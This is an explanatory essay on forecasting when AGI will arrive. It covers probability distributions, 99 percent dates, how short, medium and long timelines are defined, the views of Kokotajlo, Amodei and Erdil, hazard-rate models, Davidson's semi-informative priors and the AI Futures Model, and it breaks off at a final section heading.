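Kokotajlo has published full distributions rather than single dates. In the Forethought essay in March 2026, Ord described one for the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

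Kokotajlo is well known for expecting AGI soon, and "four years" would have been a correct report of this median. Ord objects that it would have left out a 10 percent chance of arrival within a year and a 10 percent chance that arrival takes more than 25 years. He imagines a policymaker who, after discussing the chart with Kokotajlo, finally understands that TED-AI could come next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord also breaks the forecast down by presidential term: 28 percent for the current one, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that, and 24 percent for everything later. Under this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of planning for the wrong one.

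Ord gives no 99 percent date, but a lognormal curve can supply one for illustration. The fit below is not part of Kokotajlo's forecast. Put the median at 4 years and the 90 percent date at 25 years, both counted from March 2026. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(25/4)}{1.282} \approx 1.43, \qquad t_{0.99} = 4\,e^{2.326 \times 1.43} \approx 111 \text{ years}.$$

The 99 percent date falls in the late 2130s, for a man whose name is practically a byword for short timelines.

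How well does the curve match the rest of the forecast? The presidential terms provide a check.

| By January of | Kokotajlo's forecast, from Ord's figures | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 28% | 41% |
| 2033 | 63% | 65% |
| 2037 | 76% | 76% |

The fitted curve matches very closely from 2033 on. It fits poorly early on, peaking in September 2026 rather than in 2028. A lognormal with a long enough right tail has to concentrate probability near the start.

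The 99 percent date is uncertain even if the curve matches well up to the 2050s. Ord writes only that the interval ends after 2050. If the 90 percent date was 30 years away instead of 25, the 99 percent date moves from about 111 years away to 155. The AI Futures Project gives a more exact date for Kokotajlo's January median, December 2030, which was 4.8 years from March. With that median and the original 90 percent date, the 99 percent date is only about 96 years away, because the later median makes the curve narrower. A log-logistic curve through the original two points puts it about 185 years away. If Kokotajlo gave a 2 percent chance that AGI would never arrive, there was no 99 percent date, because the total probability of arrival was only 98 percent.

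Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project brought its medians for TED-AI forward by about a year and a half, and in November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

### What a 99 percent date is good for

A forecaster with a median of 2030 can base it on how fast AI has been improving, how many chips companies have ordered, and what the newest systems still can't do. This evidence is little help in placing her 99 percent date in the 2130s. For that, she would have to know what would still be holding AI back after a century of failed attempts to build AGI, when her present ideas about AI had turned out to be badly wrong.

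Survival statisticians have the same trouble with the ends of their curves, because few patients are left by then. Putter and Andersen call it "wishful thinking" to infer a curve's behaviour at infinity from its tail. AGI forecasters also have reason to expect slower progress later on. The AI Futures Project told a reader that computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in the more distant future. The remaining uncertainty is therefore spread over more years, and evidence against short timelines could make the group less sure of the date. In practice, few people form a separate opinion about their 99 percent date. They choose a curve that looks right for the next few decades and take the 99 percent date from its formula.

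Ordinary overconfidence makes the figure even less reliable. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) describes a 1969 experiment in which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that should contain the true answer half the time. The true answer fell outside the range twice as often as inside it. Gelman proposes that people write down the range that feels right and stretch it by about half on each side, using logarithms if the quantity can't be negative.

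Suppose a forecaster's 50 percent range for AGI runs from 4 to 16 years from now, with a median of 8. Gelman's correction widens the range to between about 3 and 23 years and leaves the median unchanged. On a lognormal curve, the same correction moves the 99 percent date from 87 years away to 289. The experiment was about general overconfidence rather than AGI, so the exact factor may not apply here. But a forecaster who doesn't know whether she needs the correction is uncertain about her 99 percent date by about 200 years.

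A 99 percent date is nearly useless as a prediction and works better as a measure of how much doubt a forecaster admits. One participant in the online discussion of curves suggests a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2030, 50 percent by 2035 and 99 percent by 2040. Going from 50 to 99 percent in five years requires an average hazard rate of about 54 percent a year. If that rate were constant and 2039 ended without AGI, the forecaster would still have to think it more likely than not to arrive in 2040, after making the same wrong prediction four years in a row. Another participant replies that anyone this unsure how fast AI will improve should average over many possible rates of progress, and would then be very unlikely to reach 99 percent by 2040.

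A forecaster can run a similar check on herself by listing the ways AGI could fail to arrive by her date. If she says 99 percent by 2060, she leaves a total chance of 1 percent for everything that could delay it past then, including a long war over Taiwan's chip factories, a worldwide ban, the discovery that current methods lack something essential, and anything she hasn't thought of. If she thinks there is even a 2 percent chance that a permanent ban prevents AGI altogether, she can't have a 99 percent date.

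## How short, medium and long timelines divide the probability

People who argue about AGI usually say that somebody has "short timelines" or "long timelines", or occasionally something in between. Roughly, someone with short timelines puts most of the probability of AGI arriving around 2030, someone with medium timelines puts most of it in the next decade or two, and someone with long timelines puts most of it later this century.

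These labels have no standard cut-offs. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, wrote in 2025 that a date of 2047 would count as long "by today's standards". In the Forethought essay, Ord's example of a long timeline is the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median of 2045. But 2045 is also within two decades of the end of 2026, which would make it medium. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) calls his views "relatively bearish" but thinks most people in the world would find them "quite aggressive".

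### Three forecasts that differ only in their medians

Suppose three forecasters at the end of 2026 all use a lognormal curve with σ = 1. The short forecaster has a median of 4 years, the medium forecaster 13 years and the long forecaster 40 years. For a median of $m$ years, the chance that AGI arrives within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations from its middle. For the medium forecaster and the end of 2030, ln(4/13) is about −1.18, and 12 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. Subtracting cumulative probabilities gives the rest of the table.

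| Forecaster | Median | By end of 2030 | 2031–2046 | 2047–2100 | After 2100 | 99% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | End of 2030 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.2% | 2067 |
| Medium | End of 2039 | 12% | 55% | 29% | 4% | 2160 |
| Long | End of 2066 | 1% | 23% | 49% | 27% | 2436 |

All three leave out "never", to keep the arithmetic simple.

The forecasts overlap a good deal. The short forecaster gives a 45 percent probability to 2031–2046, the period that defines the medium view. The long forecaster's median is ten times as far away as the short forecaster's, but their 80 percent intervals still overlap. The short forecaster's interval runs from early 2028 to spring 2041, and the long forecaster's from early 2038 to 2171. The year 2039 falls within all three forecasters' intervals. The short and long forecasters give that year almost the same probability, 1.7 and 1.6 percent, while the medium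 forecaster gives it 3.2 percent.

To put a number on the overlap, draw two of the density curves on one chart and measure the area that lies under both. Identical forecasts would share 100 percent. For two lognormal curves with the same σ and medians $m_1 < m_2$, the shared area is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ln(m_2/m_1)}{2\sigma}\right).$$

People in neighbouring camps agree on how to distribute more than half of the probability. The short and medium forecasts overlap by 56 percent, the medium and long forecasts by 57 percent, and the short and long forecasts by 25 percent.

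Real forecasts can look much like this. The Forethought essay reproduces three 2023 forecasts of the year when AI could replace 99 percent of remote jobs, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Ord points out that the curves have the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently", and overlap heavily despite very different medians. The curves in the table are exact stretches of one another, so multiplying every wait in the short forecast by 3.25 gives the medium one.

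### Sorting by median, mode or a threshold year

A forecast's label depends on which feature of it you look at, usually the median. By that rule, the three forecasters keep the labels they started with. Among real forecasts, the April 2026 median of mid-2028 for an Automated Coder from Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is short, Ord's 2038 for transformative AI is medium, and the expert panel's 2050 is long.

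Other people sort forecasters by the most likely year. On a lognormal curve with σ = 1, that year (the mode) comes after only 37 percent of the median wait, so this rule moves two of the three forecasters into a shorter camp. The medium forecaster's curve peaks in autumn 2031, which most people would call "around 2030", and the long forecaster's peaks in autumn 2041.

A third rule classifies forecasts by how much probability they give to AGI arriving before some threshold year. Someone who needs until the end of 2030 to finish a safety project might call any forecast short if it gives AGI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by then. The medium forecaster's forecast would count as short under this rule, because it gives 12 percent.

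| Forecaster | By median | By mode | At least 10% by end of 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short (end of 2030) | Short (mid-2028) | Yes, 50% |
| Medium | Medium (end of 2039) | Short (autumn 2031) | Yes, 12% |
| Long | Long (end of 2066) | Medium (autumn 2041) | No, 1% |

The rules can give different answers about which of two people has the shorter timeline. Suppose one person has a median of 10 years and σ = 0.5, and another has a median of 13 years and σ = 1.5. The first has the earlier median, but the second gives AGI a 22 percent chance by the end of 2030, against 3 percent for the first. The second person's mode is also earlier, 2028 against 2034. A wide enough curve has more probability at both early and late dates than a narrow one.

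The median rule is a threshold rule with the probability fixed at 50 percent. So two people can disagree about whether somebody "has short timelines" only because one is using a threshold of 10 percent and the other 50 percent.

Ord thinks that a substantial amount of disagreement about timelines comes from people "describing different parts of the same elephant". Enthusiasts and people worried about extinction both stress that AI could transform the world in a few years, because that would matter so much if it happened. More conservative speakers reply that ten to twenty years is more likely. Ord's own distribution supports both statements. So does the medium forecaster's, which gives 12 percent to the next four years and 55 percent to the sixteen after that.

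### How the labels moved

The meaning of "short" has changed a great deal since the early 2020s. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes the debate before ChatGPT. People with short timelines said there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years, and that work should begin at once because preparations could take just as long. People with long timelines replied that nothing pointed to such AI in the next 30 years, and that it made more sense to deal with problems with existing AI, such as bias and surveillance.

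By 2025, company heads and traditional sceptics mostly gave dates for AGI between three and twenty years away. Expecting AGI in twenty years, which had once counted as a short timeline, now counted as a long one. 80,000 Hours (2025), a career advice organisation, similarly says that the debate has moved from whether AGI was possible this century to "whether it's a few years or 30 years away".

Part of this shift comes from a change in how people are sorted into camps. Toner mentions a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words defending a probability of more than 10 percent that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. Taking a modest chance seriously could then put someone in the short camp, but by 2025 people were mostly comparing medians. Today's long forecaster gives AGI a 24 percent chance within twenty years, well above the 10 percent threshold that the 2016 post defended over the same length of time.

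The meanings of these terms kept changing in 2026. In November, Mowshowitz wrote that "timelines" now typically refers to the wait for some form of superintelligence, meaning AI that does approximately everything better than people. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. Among people with similar expectations, a median of 2035 sounds long. The shift has been much smaller elsewhere. In 2025 Erdil cited the economist William Nordhaus as someone who thought the wait might exceed 100 years.

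Labels also depend on whether the cut-off is a calendar date or a number of years away. If "short" means a median within five years, someone whose median stays at the end of 2039 has a medium timeline in 2026 and a short one from the end of 2034. If "short" means a median by the end of 2032, her timeline never counts as short. A calendar cut-off makes it easier to compare statements from different years, but it is no use for classifying new forecasts once the date has passed.

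The same distinction helps explain headlines about falling timelines. The Forethought essay cites a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. If the forecast date had not changed, the wait would have fallen only to about 45 years. The other 40 years or so of the drop came from people expecting AGI sooner.

A forecaster's median moves later as years pass without AGI, even if she doesn't change her curve. If the short forecaster reaches the end of 2030 without AGI, she has to discard the half of her probability that lay before then. The median of what remains is in late 2034, nearly four years later. She can therefore say "four years" in 2026 and again in 2030 using the same curve, so her timeline is still just as short in years away, even though the calendar date she expects has moved about four years later.

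### Amodei's short timeline

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is one of the best-known people with short timelines. In a January 2025 statement quoted in the Forethought essay, he said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he wrote that AI would possibly amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He gave a mode in the first statement and added a late percentile in the second, but gave no median in either.

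A year later, Amodei left more room for delay. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he said that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be "considerably further out". In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that there was a 90 percent chance of a country of geniuses within ten years. He also had a "hunch", which he called more like 50/50, that it would take one to three years.

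He attributed half of the other 10 percent to disruptions that could delay AI by a decade, such as turmoil inside several companies at once or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. He attributed the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. AI companies can train a model on programming problems by testing whether the code runs, but they have no comparable test for a good novel. Amodei already sees skills carrying over from checkable tasks to the others, and is almost sure that this will continue. Later in the conversation, he put the ten-year figure at 95 or even 99 percent.

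These numbers are hard to reconcile with "almost certainly" by 2030. If we treat the hunch as a 50 percent chance within three years and draw a lognormal curve through that point and 90 percent at ten years, the probability by the end of 2030 is about 70 percent. With 95 percent at ten years, it rises to 75 percent. That is still a short timeline by any of the three rules, but the first curve doesn't reach 99 percent until the early 2050s.

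His main reason is that AI has kept improving as companies put more into training it. Since 2017 he has held that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic factors, above all computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and a goal that the model can keep getting better at. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, still brings gains. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, now shows the same pattern. Scores rise by a similar amount each time developers multiply the length of training, both in mathematics contests and on many other kinds of task.

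Patel objected, as other sceptics do, that if AI were close to learning as people do, companies wouldn't need to build special exercises to teach it to use Slack or a web browser. Amodei answered that the exercises are meant to produce general skill. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and handled other kinds of text badly, and models began to generalise only when developers trained them on text from all over the internet. He expects broader training to have the same effect in reinforcement learning. He accepts that models need far more data than people do, but guesses that this probably won't matter.

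Other people with short timelines rely on similar trends. BlueDot cites a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. It also cites an estimate that by 2030 companies could train models with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4.

AI is also starting to speed up its own development. In February, Amodei put the overall gain from coding models at 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. The two measures aren't comparable, because a company can produce much more code without making new discoveries much faster. Amodei calls the share of code that AI writes a very weak criterion.

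Patel also asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if its chief executive believed all this, since a country of geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei replied that he is much less sure about revenue than about the technology. Customers might take a year or two to start spending trillions, or possibly five. Anthropic has to order data centres a year or two ahead, and it would go bankrupt if it assumed tenfold annual growth and was wrong by a year. Its spending is therefore weak evidence of his timeline, for much the same reason that bets on AGI are weak evidence of probabilities.

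Amodei hasn't pushed his dates back since. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) quotes him in September as expecting AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year, a vaguer milestone than a country of geniuses. He also called for slower development that month. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 30 November he announced Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future AI. Two weeks makes little difference to a wait of one to three years, though he said the delay could grow.

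### Erdil's longer timeline

In April 2025, Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, with a 30 percent chance within ten years. Amodei's country of geniuses could exist in a few data centres, but Erdil's event is more demanding in one respect, because AI must also be cheap and plentiful enough to do the work of hundreds of millions of people.

Erdil begins by noting that most arguments for short timelines extrapolate a trend, though it isn't obvious which trend to use. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and nobody knows how impressive AI will seem when it can do all of it. Erdil prefers to extrapolate AI revenue. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He multiplies by four to cover the world, then lowers the result because other countries have fewer such jobs, and arrives at about $20 trillion.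 If AI earns that much in a year, it is probably doing the work that people now do remotely.

He then projects the revenue of NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips. It would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if it kept growing by the same percentage, but would take centuries if it kept growing by the same number of dollars, as it had roughly done since early 2023. Erdil thinks both are unrealistic and chooses a path in which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling, so each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took one year, seven doublings would take about 26 years instead of seven. He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

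This method can give three years or a couple of decades, depending on whose revenue you extrapolate and how soon you think its growth will slow. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from almost nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. At that pace it would pass Erdil's $20 trillion in 2029. Nobody expects this, and Amodei guessed that growth would slow somewhat even in 2026.

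A sudden acceleration could make any of these extrapolations too slow. Many people with short timelines expect what Erdil calls a software-only singularity, in which AI takes over AI research and makes itself more efficient, supplying more and better researchers without many new chips. Erdil doubts this for two main reasons. First, real research is messier than writing code and judging results, so automating it may be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general. Second, researchers need chips for experiments and fresh data as well as ideas, so a million more researchers might soon be held up by shortages. He admitted that these arguments are "not very strong", and gave about a 10 percent chance that within a decade AI's algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

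Erdil also expects AI to lose much of its advantage in speed and cost as it takes on harder work. This follows from Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking around a room, can be much harder for machines than chess or algebra. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine the first kind of skill and very little time for the second. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but AI agents in early 2025 were less than ten times faster at the research tasks they did.

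If that advantage disappears, AI will need about as much computing power as the brains it replaces. Erdil puts a brain at $10^{15}$ operations per second. By that measure, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched about four million brains. If prices keep falling and the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing, in 20 years it could have about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. This supports his median only weakly because, as Erdil says, nobody knows how efficiently AI will use its chips compared with a brain. A tenfold error in either direction would move the date by years.

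Some sceptics doubt that today's methods can produce AGI. 80,000 Hours mentions the researcher François Chollet, who thinks AI needs new ideas that could take a long time to find. It also notes that in mid-2025 neither financial markets nor governments were behaving as if AGI was close. That is fairly weak evidence, since markets and governments can be slow to notice things.

The two figures Erdil gave in 2025 show again how much the sorting rule matters. A lognormal curve with a median of 20 years and a 30 percent chance within ten has a σ of about 1.3. It gives 17 percent by the end of 2030, more than the medium forecaster does, and its peak is in late 2028. By the mode, Ord's example of a long timeline belongs with the short ones. (The early peak comes from the lognormal formula, and Erdil might well draw the curve differently.)

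By November 2026 Erdil had moved to Google DeepMind, and he discussed timelines with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040. If that still means remote work, his median is now five years earlier. If it now includes physical work, his forecast has shortened by more than five years, because automating both is harder. Either way, his median is now almost exactly the same as the medium forecaster's.

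His opinion about the near future has changed more than his median. He now gives a software-only singularity a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Spread evenly, that is roughly 3 to 7 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent a year in 2025, although he described the event slightly differently each time.

Kokotajlo puts the same three-year chance above 50 percent. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and he expects that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Both men told Patel that their probabilities aren't hugely different, and that the situation needs a serious plan in either case. Their predictions for the coming year are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and guide a robot to fold laundry at about human speed.

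## Where the shape of the curve comes from

A forecaster needs some reason to treat AGI as more likely in one year than in another. One way to get one is to estimate each year's hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives that year if it hasn't arrived before. Multiplying that rate by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived before gives the probability for that year.

### From yearly hazards to a curve

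Call the hazards for the next $n$ years $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_n$. AGI is still missing at the end of year $n$ only if it has failed to arrive in every one of those years, so the cumulative probability is

$$F(n) = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

Here is an invented forecast for five years.

| Year | Hazard | Chance of no AGI before that year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Cumulative probability |
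|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 2029 | 15% | 85.5% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| 2030 | 15% | 72.7% | 10.9% | 38.2% |
| 2031 | 10% | 61.8% | 6.2% | 44.4% |

The hazards add up to 55 percent, but the cumulative probability reaches only 44 percent, because each hazard applies only to the futures in which AGI hasn't arrived yet. For the same reason, 2030 gets less probability than 2029 although both years have the same hazard. A density curve can therefore slope downwards even if the forecaster gives every year the same hazard.

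The next table compares three people who all give AGI about a 50 percent chance by the end of 2037.

| Yearly hazard from 2027 | Most likely year | By 2031 | By 2037 | By 2046 | By 2076 | 99% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: 1%, 2%, 3% and so on | 2036 | 14% | 50% | 90% | Over 99.9% | 2055 |
| Constant: 6% | 2027 | 27% | 49% | 71% | 95% | 2101 |
| Falling: 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on | 2027 | 35% | 51% | 60% | 64% | None |

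A steadily rising hazard produces a hump with a short tail. With a falling hazard, most of the chance of AGI arriving comes early, and the cumulative curve then flattens. The third person's cumulative curve never rises above about 64 percent, so her hazards imply about a 36 percent chance that AGI never arrives, even if she has never considered that possibility.

Most published curves combine the first and third patterns. The hazard rises for some years as companies buy more chips and AI gets better at helping with research, then falls as that growth slows. This gives the curve a steep climb and a long right tail.

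The hazard can also fall simply because the forecaster doesn't know what it is. Suppose she thinks AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy, with a hazard of 20 percent a year, or hard, with a hazard of 1 percent. Her overall hazard starts at 10.5 percent. After ten years without AGI, she should give only an 11 percent chance to "fairly easy", and her hazard is down to 3 percent. It falls because she has learned that AGI is probably hard, not because AGI has become harder. Her curve reaches 49 percent after ten years and gains 9 points in the next ten.

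### Davidson's prior

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on this kind of learning. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021), he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person hears how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson then estimates what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

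Davidson treats each past year as a trial that could have produced AGI but didn't. The classic rule for such cases is Pierre-Simon Laplace's, which he used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after $n$ failures the chance of success on the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. Applied year by year, this gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

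The rule has an absurd consequence, though. As the research group Epoch AI points out in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year and 91 percent within ten. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose four things:

- the chance of success on the first trial, $p_1$;
- a number of "virtual successes", $v$, which controls how slowly failures change the forecaster's mind;
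- the date when serious attempts began;
- what counts as a trial.

After $n$ failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

$$\frac{v}{v/p_1 + n}.$$

With $v = 1$ and $p_1 = 1/2$, this is Laplace's rule again. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the probability for the next trial to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson prefers one virtual success, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 then implies a 50% chance of AGI within about 300 years.

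The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to pin down. Davidson looked at how long it took to develop other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and how often inventions have transformed work and society. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for a calendar year, with 1/300 in the middle. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures since 1956, so the hazard for 2021 was 1/364, or about 0.27 percent. Multiplying out the sixteen years to 2036 leaves

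$$1 - \frac{363}{379} \approx 4.2\%.$$

Taken alone, this version has a very long tail. Its median is 2383, and it reaches a 99 percent probability of AGI only after about 36,000 years.

But a year may be the wrong unit, since far more people were working on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or as a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Under the latter definition, a tenfold increase in computing power counts as 231 trials whether it takes twenty years or two. Davidson expected both quantities to grow quickly, so many more trials would happen before 2036. His central estimate rose from 4 percent with calendar years to 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with computing power.

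He then combined the three, giving each an initial weight of 30 percent and reserving 10 percent for AGI being impossible. After adjusting the weights for the lack of AGI so far, he arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave from 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

Davidson deliberately left out most of the evidence, including how capable AI already was and how fast it was improving, because he wanted a starting point that people could then adjust for that evidence. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that the omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI was still a long way from AGI. By the end of 2026 the omission makes them too low, because the calculation counts six more years without AGI but none of the progress AI made in those years. The calendar-year hazard falls from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 to 2.6 percent,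 mostly because fewer years remain.

Davidson's later model does account for computing power and automation, and with his settings it predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His original method is hardly a forecast any more, but it still seems right to treat seventy years without AGI as weak evidence against getting it soon. Under his framework, anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5 percent chance by 2036 must either have thought from the outset that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or be relying on evidence that he left out.

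### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, starts from what AI can already do. Its central quantity is effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by that gain in efficiency. If a company uses four times as many chips and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

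The model projects how many chips and researchers the leading company will have, and from these it works out how fast its methods improve. If $S$ is software efficiency and $R$ is research effort, then

$$\text{growth rate of } S = \frac{R}{S^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, a company has to double its research effort every time efficiency doubles, just to keep improving at the same rate. Research effort depends on coding, on computing power for experiments, and on the skill with which researchers choose those experiments. As AI takes over the coding, effort goes up and progress accelerates, though a shortage of chips for experiments limits the gain.

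The modellers still need to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In December they estimated this from METR's time horizons. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. Researchers fit a curve to an AI's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80 percent of the time in a stricter version. An AI with a two-hour horizon can do tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them in five minutes.

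METR originally found a doubling time of seven months, or growth of about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer trend at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. A forecaster gets a date by extending the trend to the horizon that an Automated Coder would need.

But nobody knows what that horizon is. Daniel Kokotajlo wondered in December whether one month would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. His colleague Eli Lifland's central estimate was 125 years. Going from one month to 125 years takes between ten and eleven doublings, or three and a half years at four months per doubling and more than six years at seven months.

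The modellers also have to decide whether each doubling will take less time than the last. They reason that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. If the first doubling takes six months and each one after that takes 10 percent less time, the horizon reaches infinity in five years. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no AI needs an infinite horizon. The reader argued that a programmer might do about ten years of programming in a career, so an AI that can reliably do a ten-year task is already superhuman. The modellers accept this as a reasonable alternative. Switching to doublings of equal length moved Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also assumed the faster recent trend.

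### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the requirement. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now $u$, the excess doubles every $d$ months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $U$, the wait is

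$$d \times \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1} \text{ months}.$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. These estimates put the arrival of the Automated Coder 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026, but employees of an AI company may well exaggerate. Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex. On 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken an engineer without AI more than 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, partly because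 engineers without AI would build different things. If uplift in August was 1.04, Kokotajlo's other figures imply that the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2030.

The revenue method relates the leading AI company's revenue to its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first has an Automated Coder, then find the index score that matches that revenue. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips companies set aside for customers.

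### From many runs to one distribution

Each forecaster gives the model a range of values for every uncertain input. The computer draws one value from each range, simulates the future, records when each milestone arrives and starts again with new values. After thousands of runs, the cumulative probability for a date is the share of runs in which the milestone has arrived by then.

Nine runs using Kokotajlo's figures for uplift show why such distributions skew to the right. In these runs, the doubling time and the current excess over 1 are each set to half his estimate, equal to it or twice as large. The nine combinations give waits of 8, 11, 13, 16, 21, 26, 32, 42 and 52 months. The median is still 21 months, but the earliest run comes 13 months before it and the latest 31 months after. Errors that multiply stretch the late side further because they can keep doubling a wait but can never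 shorten it below zero.

A forecaster runs the model with each of the three anchors, averages the results with more weight on the methods she trusts, and then adjusts the answer by hand. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in August, thought the model's 70 percent probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60 percent. The table shows the final forecasts from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible.

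| Automated Coder | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland needs two and a half years to get from 10 to 50 percent, and almost 41 years to get from 50 to 90.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement deserves only modest weight, because he chose the inputs for all three methods himself and the rest of the model is the same each time. The group admits they may have been subconsciously biased towards figures that confirmed their existing views.

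### What could be wrong with the model

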